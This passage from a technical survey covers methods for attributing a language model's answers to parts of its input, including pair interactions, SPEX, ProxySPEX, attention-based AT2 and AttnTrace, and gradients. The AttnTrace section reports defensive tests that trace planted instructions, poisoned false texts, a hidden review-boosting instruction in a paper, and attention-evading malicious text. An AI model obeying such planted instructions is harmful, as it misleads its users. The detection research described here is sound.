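Suppose page 90 of the lawyer's contract lets the seller raise prices once every two Supply Periods, and a definition on page 12 sets a Supply Period at nine months. When asked how often prices can rise, the model answers "every 18 months", a figure that appears on neither page. If the probability of this answer is 0.9 with both passages and 0.1 otherwise, as in the Alice and Charlie example, leave-one-out again gives each passage 0.8 and the Shapley value gives each 0.4.

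Both methods identify the right passages. But if eight passages in the contract score about 0.4, the list doesn't show that page 12 and page 90 are connected. A lawyer who plans to amend the definition needs to know this, because the amendment would also change how often prices can rise.

A contract of 1,000 passages has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Removing each pair in turn means processing about 50 billion tokens, 500 times as many as leave-one-out. If the answer depends on both passages in a pair, each has a high leave-one-out score, so testing only the 190 pairs among the 20 highest-scoring passages would find the link. If either passage is enough on its own, both score zero and this shortcut misses them.

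### Masking pairs at random

The Masked Sampling Procedure can score pairs of blocks with the same kind of random runs it uses for single blocks. A run masks two given blocks together with probability P², so masking them together J times takes J/P² runs on average. For J = 100, that is 10,000 runs at P = 0.1 and 400 at P = 0.5, whatever the length of the text.

Stremmel and colleagues compare this with Sampling and Occlusion, which by their count would need 100 million runs for a text of 1,000 tokens. That count treats every token as a separate unit. If the text is divided into blocks of ten tokens, it has 4,950 pairs of blocks, and 100 runs per pair would take 495,000 runs. Removing each pair once would take 4,950 runs, about half as many as random masking at P = 0.1.

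As with single blocks, the other blocks add noise. Suppose a researcher estimates an interaction from four averages: the runs that masked both blocks, only the first, only the second, and neither. If masking block j always lowers the probability by a_j, the variance of the estimate over N runs is about

$$\frac{1}{N\,P(1-P)}\sum_j a_j^2,$$

where the sum covers all the other blocks. For single blocks the masking probability canceled out, but here it remains, and P = 0.5 gives the least noise per run.

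A full-length medical chart of 3,277 blocks has 5.4 million pairs of blocks, and with that many pairs, the highest score that arises by chance is typically about five standard errors above zero. If ten blocks each have an effect of a, 400 runs at P = 0.5 give a standard error of 0.32a. An unrelated pair would then appear to have an interaction of about 1.6a, which is larger than the effect of any single block. With 10,000 runs at P = 0.1, the highest chance score falls to about 0.5a.

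Stremmel and colleagues scored pairs of text blocks in 15 discharge summaries, with 10,000 runs each. The interacting blocks were a median of 490 tokens apart, and the researchers conclude that the model combines information from distant parts of a document. But pure noise would have produced a similar distance, because two blocks picked at random from a typical summary of 1,430 tokens are more than 400 tokens apart half the time.

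### The Fourier expansion

Instead of scoring every pair, one can try to find the few combinations that matter. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, do this by writing the model's response to ablations as a sum with one term for every set of passages. Mathematicians call this the Fourier expansion of a function of on/off inputs:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),\qquad F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}v(S).$$

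Here S is the set of passages that an ablation leaves in place. The sign in front of F(T) is plus if S contains an even number of the passages in T, and minus if the number is odd. The coefficient F(T) measures how strongly the output follows this pattern of signs.

Two passages give four ablations and four coefficients. The table shows how the coefficients are calculated for the price example, where the answer needs both passages, and for the *Andor* example, where either is enough. Each sum lists the outputs for neither passage, only the first, only the second, and both, in that order.

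| Coefficient | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| F(∅) | (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.3 | (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.7 |
| F({1}) | (0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.9)/4 = −0.2 | (0.1 − 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9)/4 = −0.2 |
| F({2}) | (0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.9)/4 = −0.2 | (0.1 + 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9)/4 = −0.2 |
| F({1,2}) | (0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.2 | (0.1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = −0.2 |

The coefficients for single passages are the same in both cases, and only the sign of the pair's coefficient differs. The interaction is four times the pair's coefficient, which is 0.8 in one case and −0.8 in the other. In a longer input, 4F({i,j}) is the interaction of passages i and j averaged over all selections of the other passages.

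Kang and colleagues give a formula for the Shapley value in terms of these coefficients:

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

The sum includes only sets of odd size, so the coefficients of pairs do not affect Shapley values. This is why the Shapley values are 0.4 in both examples.

A different expansion, the Möbius transform, would describe the price example more simply, as 0.1, plus 0.8 if both passages are present. But its coefficient for a set of five passages adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so their errors accumulate. According to Kang and colleagues, an earlier algorithm based on the Möbius transform failed in practice because of this noise. A Fourier coefficient instead averages over all the ablations.

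### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

An input of a thousand passages has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients, too many to compute. SPEX assumes that nearly all are close to zero and that the large ones belong to small sets, usually of fewer than five passages. It then uses ablations that add many coefficients together, selected so that each sum is likely to contain at most one large coefficient.

A third passage, about pallets, shows how this works. Let passage 1 be the price clause, passage 2 the definition and passage 3 the pallets. Run four ablations in which passage 3 is present exactly when passage 1 is: nothing, passages 1 and 3, passage 2 alone, and all three. Applying the two-passage formula to the four outputs gives these sums:

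$$F(\varnothing)+F(\{1,3\}),\quad F(\{1\})+F(\{3\}),\quad F(\{2\})+F(\{1,2,3\}),\quad F(\{1,2\})+F(\{2,3\}).$$

The last sum is 0.2, which could come from {1,2} or {2,3}. Repeating the four ablations with passage 3 absent where it was present, and present where it was absent, changes the sign of every coefficient whose set includes passage 3. A sum from {2,3} would therefore become −0.2. The sum is still 0.2, so it comes from {1,2}.

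For a long input, SPEX proceeds as follows:

1. Draw eight random selections of passages and combine them in all 256 possible ways. A passage is present in a combination if an odd number of the selections used contain it.
2. Run the model on these 256 ablations and transform the outputs into 256 sums. Every coefficient falls into exactly one sum.
3. Repeat the 256 ablations with various groups of passages flipped, and record which sums change sign.
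4. Work out from each sum's sign changes which set of passages its large coefficient belongs to.
5. Subtract this coefficient from every sum that contains it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so return to step 4.

SPEX does this with three independent draws of the eight selections, because coefficients that fall into the same sum in one draw usually fall into different sums in another. With 100 large coefficients, each has about a 68% chance of being the only large one in its sum in a given draw, and about a 97% chance of being the only one in at least one of the three draws.

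Flipping passages one at a time would take 1,000 rounds. SPEX flips them in groups, and each flip shows whether the unknown set contains an odd or even number of the flipped passages. The groups come from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. With such a code, a sender adds check digits to a message so that the receiver can work out which digits arrived wrong. SPEX treats the passages in the unknown set as the wrong digits and the sign changes as the check digits.

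The code can correct five errors in total, and each passage in the set counts as one error, as does each misread sign. SPEX can therefore identify a pair of passages even if noise has reversed three signs, but it can identify a set of five only if every sign is right. A refinement that gives less weight to uncertain signs can tolerate somewhat more noise.

For 1,000 passages, 55 flips are enough. With the unflipped ablations, that makes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 forward passes, compared with 31,488 for 100 passages. The number of forward passes grows slowly with the number of passages, but it is already high at 100. If each ablation keeps half of a 100,000-token text, the model processes about 2.2 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as for leave-one-out.

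### How well SPEX predicts ablations

Earlier methods scored every combination up to a fixed size, which mostly limited them to about 20 features. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets, using some inputs with about 1,000 features or more. The datasets were film reviews, HotpotQA, and DROP, whose questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a text. The features were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two.

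They used the coefficients to predict the model's output for 10,000 new random ablations of each text and measured R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average output.

| Dataset | Features | SPEX | Best single-feature scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
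| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Kang and colleagues report a gain of up to 20% on large inputs, but on all three datasets the gain was smaller for the longest texts than for some shorter ones. The longest texts were only a few pages of a contract, and the tests used small models, a film review classifier and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

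R² also favors methods designed to predict the effects of random ablations, as the LDS does. An estimate of Shapley values, which have a different purpose, often had a negative R².

One case study tested an explanation by changing the input. In a modified trolley problem, the trolley is moving away from five people tied to the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found an interaction between these and the words "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms nearly eliminated the errors. This is good evidence that the wording of the familiar puzzle misled the model.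 Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would show whether the combination was necessary.

### ProxySPEX

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of forward passes by assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If a set of three passages has a large coefficient, the pairs within it usually do too. In the two-passage table, for example, the single passages and the pair all have coefficients of size 0.2.

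To check this assumption, they took the largest coefficients for 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. They removed one member at a time from each coefficient's set and checked whether the remaining set also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, more than 80% did. They did not run this check on questions about documents, where a definition and a clause might interact.

ProxySPEX runs the language model on random ablations of the input, then fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Each tree predicts the output through a series of checks on which passages are present, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The trees are a surrogate model, not a smaller language model as the method's name might suggest.

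The coefficients can be computed exactly from the trees. In the price example, a tree could split first on passage 1. If passage 1 is absent, the tree predicts 0.1. If it is present, the tree splits on passage 2 and predicts 0.1 without it or 0.9 with it. The branch without passage 1 has an average of 0.1 and a coefficient of 0 for {2}. The branch with passage 1 has an average of 0.5 and a coefficient of (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4 for {2}. Half the sum of the two branches' values gives the coefficients for sets that exclude passage 1: F(∅) = (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3 and F({2}) = (0 − 0.4)/2 = −0.2. Half the difference, absent minus present, gives the coefficients for sets that include it: F({1}) = (0.1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.2 and F({1,2}) = (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.2. All four coefficients match the table.

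ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the forward passes. It ran only three to five times faster, because fitting the trees also takes time. Its R² was about 15% to 25% higher than a linear surrogate model's, and it kept nearly all its accuracy on film reviews and captioned images with about 200 coefficients.

The tests used inputs of up to 512 words or 128 sentences, and between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n ablations for n features. For 1,000 passages, this would be 20,000 to 80,000 ablations, so ProxySPEX may still require a lot of computation for a long contract.

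*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with ProxySHAP. It computes interactions from the trees much faster, so the trees can be deeper, and it can also estimate and correct their errors. Across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and other data, it had lower error than ProxySPEX.

The correction helps less for larger sets, because the bound on its variance grows with n^(k−1) divided by the number of ablations, where n is the number of passages and k is the size of the largest sets. With 1,000 passages, keeping this bound small would require far more than 1,000 ablations for pairs and far more than a million for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, and otherwise rely on the trees alone.

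### When the assumptions fail

Trees can miss an interaction between passages when no smaller subset of those passages has an effect. Suppose two amendments each swap the duties of buyer and seller, and the question is who pays for transport. The model gives its original answer with probability 0.9 if both amendments are present or both are absent, and 0.1 if only one is present. Each amendment alone then has a coefficient of zero, and the pair has a coefficient of 0.4. A tree that chooses one split at a time gains nothing by splitting on either amendment first. In a simulation by Butler and colleagues with ten interactions of five features each and no effects from smaller sets of features, boosted trees did poorly.

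Other questions have too many coefficients. If the model needs all d passages, or if any one of d copies is enough, every nonempty subset of them has a coefficient of the same size, which is 0.8/2ᵈ when the total effect is 0.8. Five copies of a fact produce 31 coefficients of size 0.025. If the question is how many clauses mention a deposit, and the model needs all 20 of them to answer correctly, there are more than a million coefficients, each smaller than 0.000001.

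Two papers report that interactions in language models are sparse. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the largest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced the model's outputs for all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input with n features. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which studies supervised fine-tuning, also finds that only a small fraction of interactions are large. But testing every masked version is possible only for small n. For ten features, 3% of the interactions is about 30, but for 1,000 passages it would be impossibly many. Sparsity therefore helps with long inputs only if the number of large interactions stays in the hundreds.

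The SPEX results don't settle whether long texts have fewer interactions. The average number of coefficients SPEX found fell from 370 for reviews of 8 to 15 words to 82 for reviews of more than 1,000 words. But R² also fell, from 1.00 to 0.71, so SPEX may have missed more interactions in the longer reviews.

Two passages can also interact on one scale but not on another. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.009 with neither passage, 0.09 with either one alone and 0.9 with both. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.09 + 0.009 = 0.729 in probability, but zero in log-probability, because each passage makes the answer ten times as likely whether or not the other is present.

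### Using hundreds of interactions

A list of 200 coefficients is hard to read, a limitation that Kang et al. and Butler et al. both acknowledge. The lawyer could filter the list for interactions that involve the definition on page 12. The sign of a pair's coefficient also helps. When both passages support the answer, a positive coefficient suggests that they work together, and a negative one suggests that they duplicate each other.

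The coefficients can also show, for example, which five passages would change the output most if all five were removed. These may not be the five with the highest individual scores, because two of those may be copies of the same fact while a third copy remains in the input. ProxySPEX instead searches for the best set with an integer program, a standard optimization method for yes-or-no choices, which requires no further runs of the language model. On all four of its datasets, removing the sets it chose changed the output more than removing those chosen by a linear surrogate model.

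The lawyer can then check any pair directly by computing

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})-v(N\setminus\{j\})+v(N\setminus\{i,j\}).$$

For the price example, this is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. It measures the interaction in the full contract, whereas the Fourier coefficient averages over versions with about half the text missing. Checking 200 pairs takes at most 601 forward passes, fewer than leave-one-out takes on the 1,000 passages.

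## Using attention weights as evidence

Deleting text shows what an answer depends on, but each deletion requires another run of the model. The model computes attention weights while it answers, so using them requires no altered inputs or extra runs. If the attention weight from the words "60 days" to the schedule in the lawyer's contract is large, the figure may have come from there, but the weight alone does not prove it.

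In an attention head, each token has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token i gives to an earlier token j is

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{t\le i}e^{s_{it}}},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},$$

where q_i is token i's query, k_j is token j's key and d is the number of entries in each vector. The exponentials turn the scores s_ij into positive weights that add up to one, a step called softmax. The head then outputs the sum of the value vectors in these proportions. A token's contribution therefore depends on its value as well as its weight. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds less to the output than one with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5.

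The simplest attribution method runs the model once on the input followed by the answer. It then averages the attention weights from the answer's tokens to each passage's tokens across all heads and layers.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention on text classification and question answering. They used recurrent networks, not transformers. Each network read the text in both directions, and a single attention layer combined its outputs.

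"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention ranks words in the same order as gradients and leave-one-out do. On film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.14. The paper also looked for different attention weights that gave the same prediction. For one negative review, the model's attention emphasized "waste", from "what a waste of time", but weights that emphasized "was" gave almost the same prediction. The paper concluded that highlighting words with high attention is misleading, since "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction.

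In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace had overwritten them separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones on some of the tasks, which made those tasks poor tests of attention.

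"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether learned attention weights carried information by using them to guide a simpler model that processed each word separately. When predicting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, this model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. On a similar task about anemia, those alternative weights did just as well as the originals. The paper argues that attention can provide an explanation without being the only possible one.

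In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the highest attention weight to zero and found that the model's decision usually stayed the same. This surprised them because the models typically spread attention over ten or fewer sentences. As with leave-one-out, though, the decision would also stay the same if another sentence supported it.

Another result from Jain and Wallace matters more for today's models. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Mixing information between words before the attention layer therefore seems to weaken the link between a word's weight and its influence, and transformers mix information between words in every layer.

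### Influence through intermediate tokens

A token can influence the output through other tokens even if its direct attention weight is zero, both in models with sparse attention, such as Big Bird, and in models with full attention.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) gives an upper bound on how strongly one token's final representation can respond to a small change in another token. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each path between the two tokens, then adds up the products. Suppose the word "notice" in the question attends to the contract's schedule with a weight of 0.4, and the answer attends to "notice" with a weight of 0.5 in a later layer. This path contributes 0.2 to the sum, even if the answer doesn't attend to the schedule directly.

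Multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers adds up all the paths, but this requires the full matrices. The result is also only an upper bound. It doesn't account for what the value vectors contain, so a large total doesn't show that the schedule affected the answer.

### Attention sinks

Much of a model's attention goes to tokens with no relevant content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named these tokens attention sinks. In the Llama-2 models they are the first few tokens of the input, and in BERT they include a marker that separates sentences. Barbero and colleagues found that on a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to a marker at the start of the text.

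A head's weights must add up to one, so it has to attend to some token even when none is relevant. One head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. The first token's value vector is the smallest, so attending to it changes almost nothing. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also found that the first token has unusually small keys and values.

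Removing the start marker can badly degrade models trained to rely on it, as *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. An ablation could therefore give the marker a high score even though it contains no information about the contract.

An explanation can easily leave out the start marker, but some attention sinks lie inside the passages. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) observed in *AttnTrace* that a passage's attention weight tends to collect on a few tokens, such as periods. They suspect that the model uses these tokens to gather information from the whole sentence. If so, high attention on a period can be a sign that the model used the sentence before it.

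Averaging attention weights over a whole passage can hide a few tokens with high weights. If five tokens in a 100-token passage have weights of 0.001 and the rest have weights near zero, the average is about 0.00005. An irrelevant passage whose tokens all have weights of 0.00006 would rank higher.

### Attention dispersion

Passages that support the same answer reduce each other's attention weights. If m tokens have identical keys, they get identical scores and therefore identical weights, and because all the weights add up to one, each of these tokens gets at most 1/m. For example, if five clauses state the notice period in the same way, the matching token in each gets a weight of at most 0.2.

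Wang and colleagues prove a more general bound. For m tokens that support the answer, the highest weight satisfies

$$\alpha_{\max}\le\frac{1}{1+(m-1)\,e^{-\sigma\sqrt{2m}}},\qquad \sigma=\lVert q\rVert\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{d}}.$$

Here q is the query of the answer's first token, and λ_max is the variance of the m keys along the direction where they vary most. The standard deviation of the m scores is at most σ. If the keys are identical, σ is zero and the bound is 1/m.

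| Highest possible weight under the bound | m = 5 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 (identical keys) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| σ = 1 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The bound is useful only when the keys are nearly identical. For any fixed σ above zero, it approaches 1 as m grows, so it eventually rules nothing out. Wang and colleagues also measured dispersion directly. They replaced more and more ordinary texts, one for one, with false texts supporting the same answer, keeping the length constant. As the number of false texts grew, the highest weight on any token in them fell steadily.

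Splitting attention among copies of a passage does less damage than repetition does to leave-one-out. Five copies with weights of 0.2 each may still stand out among a thousand irrelevant passages, whereas leave-one-out gives all five a score of zero.

Irrelevant text also takes weight away from the evidence. If one token's score is higher than the scores of n other tokens by Δ, its weight is 1/(1 + ne^(−Δ)). To get half the weight, the token needs a lead of 6.9 over 1,000 tokens and 11.5 over 100,000. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives this logarithmic growth in the required lead. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that a transformer with a finite vocabulary can't keep increasing the lead, so every weight falls toward zero as the input grows.

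In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in inputs of up to about a million tokens. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to name the document that answers a question. Its accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000. In the layer where the model selects its answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. They computed this share from both the weights and the value vectors, so it reflects what the layer passes on better than the weights alone do.

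With 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads ranked the right document first for 33% of the questions, but the model named it for only 18.8%. An explanation based on one of those heads would sometimes highlight the right document for an answer that came from elsewhere.

### AT2

Averaging attention weights over all heads treats the heads as equally informative, but they do very different things. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), Phi-3.5-mini outputs the length of a football player's shortest field goal. One head attends to the three field-goal distances in the text, while others attend to apparently unrelated words. Averaging over all heads puts the highest weight on a seemingly arbitrary token.

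Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. Let A_h(i) be the total attention that head h gives to passage i, averaged over the answer's tokens. The passage's attribution score is

$$\tau_i=\sum_h\theta_h A_h(i),$$

where θ_h is a learned coefficient for the head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of these coefficients.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take 2,000 training examples and run 32 random ablations of each, masking each token with a probability of one half. They predict the effect of an ablation by adding up the scores of the remaining tokens, and adjust the coefficients to maximize the correlation between these predictions and the logit of the answer's actual probability. Like CONTEXTCITE, AT2 is a linear surrogate model, but it reuses the same coefficients for new texts instead of fitting new weights for every answer.

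Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. CONTEXTCITE uses at least 32 per answer, so AT2 saves computation after about 2,000 answers. Once trained, AT2 scores a new answer in less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute discarded attention weights.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on news summaries and three question-answering datasets. It did about as well as surrogate models fitted to many ablations of each text, both on the LDS and on the fall in log-probability after removing the top five passages. It consistently did better than gradients and plain averaging. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

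AT2 can also improve answers. On HotpotQA, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the passages that AT2 scored lowest and asked the model again. The answers improved more than when they scored the passages by plain averaging or with a surrogate model fitted to 32 ablations.

### AttnTrace

AttnTrace gives every head the same weight but changes how it averages over tokens and passages. It works as follows:

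1. Draw a random 40% of the passages and run the model on these passages, the question and the original answer.
2. Average the attention that each token in these passages receives from the answer, over all heads and layers.
3. Score each passage by the average of its five highest-weighted tokens.
4. Repeat this for 30 random subsets and average each passage's scores, counting zero whenever the passage was absent.

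Using only the top five tokens prevents low-weight tokens from hiding the important ones. The random subsets reduce dispersion. If five passages are interchangeable, a subset that contains one of them contains 1.6 of the others on average. If their keys are also identical, the maximum weight that passage can receive rises from 0.2 when all five are present to an average of about 0.46 in these subsets.

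This doesn't fully explain why the subsets help. Within one head, the ratio between two tokens' weights depends only on their scores. If the queries and keys stay the same, removing a competing copy raises the weights of all remaining tokens by the same factor, including irrelevant ones. The benefit may come from averaging over heads. In a head that puts most of its weight on the start marker, removing other text adds little weight to irrelevant passages. In a head that attends mostly to the answer, it adds a lot of weight to the remaining copies.

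Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace with Llama-3.1-8B on the MuSiQue documents with planted instructions from the TracLLM tests. They also used HotpotQA questions with 50 retrieved passages, including planted false texts, five written for each question. Each method reported five passages.

| Method | Precision, planted instructions (MuSiQue) | Seconds | Precision, false texts (HotpotQA) | Seconds |
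|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Keep-one | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| RAGOrigin | 0.99 | 9.2 | 0.97 | 4.1 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

On HotpotQA, AttnTrace had a precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM, and took about 8 seconds instead of 135. But these inputs were fairly short, and on the longer MuSiQue documents its lead was only 0.05. With another model, Qwen-2-7B, AttnTrace was no more precise on MuSiQue than TracLLM or keep-one.

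AT2's coefficients helped with planted instructions, but with false texts they did worse than plain averaging. Wang and colleagues suggest that the most useful heads differ between tasks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found instead that the coefficients transfer well, but none of their tests involved planted text.

RAGOrigin, which scores each passage independently, was as precise as AttnTrace and faster. But when Wang and colleagues split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them through the MuSiQue documents, RAGOrigin's precision fell to 0.33, compared with 0.78 for AttnTrace. AttnTrace also matched or beat TracLLM's recall when the model needed two planted texts together. Attention can identify passages that matter only in combination, but the scores don't show which passages belong together.

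The 30 subsets together contain 12 times as much text as the input, or 1.2 million tokens for an input of 100,000. This is slightly less than CONTEXTCITE processes with 32 ablations. Memory is a tighter limit. On a 30,000-token input, plain averaging used 74.8 gigabytes and AttnTrace used 39.9. If memory use grows linearly, AttnTrace would need about 94 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens, which would exceed an A100's memory unless the user chose smaller subsets.

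### Explaining a closed model with an open one

Outsiders can't read the attention weights of closed models, so Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the text and the closed model's answer and used Llama's weights instead. When each document contained three copies of a planted instruction, AttnTrace had a recall of 0.92 for GPT-5's answers and 0.93 for Llama's own. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer for 60% of the documents, and for none after Wang and colleagues removed the five passages that AttnTrace had selected. Because this check used GPT-5 itself, it confirms that the selected passages had caused the wrong answers.

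Another test used an 18,350-word research paper, found online, that already contained a hidden instruction to write a positive review. GPT-4o-mini reviewed the paper and recommended acceptance, and AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the passage with the hidden instruction first. *AgentWatcher* (2026) applies a similar approach to the actions of AI agents, using a separate model's attention weights when the agent's own model is closed.

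Like other proxies, the open model may rely on a different passage than the closed model did, so its attention weights may point to the wrong one. Removing the selected passage and running the closed model again would reveal this mistake, provided no other passage supports the same answer.

### Documents with images

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) uses attention weights on documents that contain both text and images. It uses a version of Qwen3-VL with about 30 billion parameters and selects heads from 90 labeled examples. For each example, it runs the model on the original document and again after replacing the evidence with text or images of the same size from another document. It favors heads whose attention to the evidence falls most after the replacement, and scores heads lower if they spread their attention evenly.

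This procedure measures how the replacement changes a head's attention. It doesn't test whether the head's attention changes the answer, although the paper calls the procedure causal. About 11 of the top 20 heads selected for text are also among the top 20 for images.

To explain a new answer, the method averages the selected heads' attention over each image and each stretch of text, then cites each one whose average is above a threshold. The benchmark has 608 test questions. The table compares the method's F1 scores with those of the same model when prompted to name its sources.

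| Evidence | Prompting the model | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.485 | 0.596 |
| Images only | 0.617 | 0.776 |
| Text and images | 0.493 | 0.582 |

Attention was also about seven times faster, taking 2.2 seconds per answer instead of 15.7. The paper describes the method as competitive with GPT-5.4. With images, it did better than every GPT-5.4 prompting method tested in the paper. With text, however, GPT-5.4 with a search tool reached an F1 of 0.888, far above the 0.665 for attention with the same tool.

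These scores measure corroboration, because a model wrote the questions and answers from chosen pieces of evidence and the method had to find those pieces again. The benchmark's 20 documents also average only about 4,500 words and 13 images, so the scores are weak evidence of how the method would perform on reports of several hundred pages.

### Attention as predictor and as mechanism

A user can treat attention weights as a way to predict ablation effects with little compute, or as a record of how the model reached its answer. AT2 requires only the first interpretation, because its coefficients are useful if they predict ablation effects well, whatever the heads do inside the model. But its scores have the same limits as the ablations it learned from, and the HotpotQA result suggests that users should check the coefficients on each new kind of task.

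To show that attention is part of the mechanism behind a prediction, researchers have to change the attention weights and observe the output. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that raising the attention between related words in certain heads improves performance. This shows that those heads affect the output, but it doesn't show that attention weights averaged over a thousand heads describe the model's computation.

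Wang and colleagues also tested AttnTrace against a deliberate attack, in which they optimized a malicious text to produce a chosen answer while attracting as little attention as possible in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The attack succeeded on at least 94% of the questions, but AttnTrace, using that same layer, ranked the malicious text first every time. This test avoids Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection to Jain and Wallace, who changed the weights by hand, because here the model computed its own weights from a changed text. Still, the failure of one search method on one small model doesn't prove that no text could control the answer while attracting little attention.

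The two interpretations conflict when the model attends strongly to a passage but removing it doesn't change the answer. Suppose the model attends strongly to the schedule but would have answered "60 days" without the contract. The schedule's high score is then a wrong prediction of the ablation effect, but it may still describe the computation correctly. The model may have read the figure from the schedule even though it could have produced it from knowledge stored in its weights. Trinh and colleagues tested how four attribution methods handle such knowledge, but none of the four uses the model's attention weights.

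## Gradients and relevance scores

Attention weights cover only one kind of step in the model's computation, but derivatives cover every step because the chain rule includes all the paths from the answer back to the input. One backward pass computes the derivatives for every token and takes about twice the computation of a forward pass. Including the forward pass, scoring 100,000 tokens takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, while leave-one-out on 1,000 passages takes 1,001. Computing derivatives requires the model's weights, so explaining a closed model again requires an open proxy.

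### Gradients and saturation

Let F be the log-probability of the answer and e_i the embedding of token i, the vector of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model. The gradient g_i = ∇F with respect to e_i shows how fast F changes with each of these numbers. Researchers turn it into a score in several ways:

- The plain gradient score is the length of the vector, ‖g_i‖. It measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the token, but not whether the token supports the answer.
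- Gradient times input is e_i · g_i. It estimates how far F would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the slope stays the same all the way.
- Integrated gradients average the slope along a straight path from a baseline input e′, such as all zeros, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(e_i-e'_i)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{e_i}F\bigl(e'+\alpha(e-e')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients add up to F(e) − F(e′), much as Shapley values add up to the total rise in v. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at several points, each of which requires its own forward and backward pass.

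The slope can be misleading when part of the model is saturated, meaning that more input hardly changes its output. Suppose that F is a constant plus

$$4\,\sigma(10x_1-5)+0.5\,x_2,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

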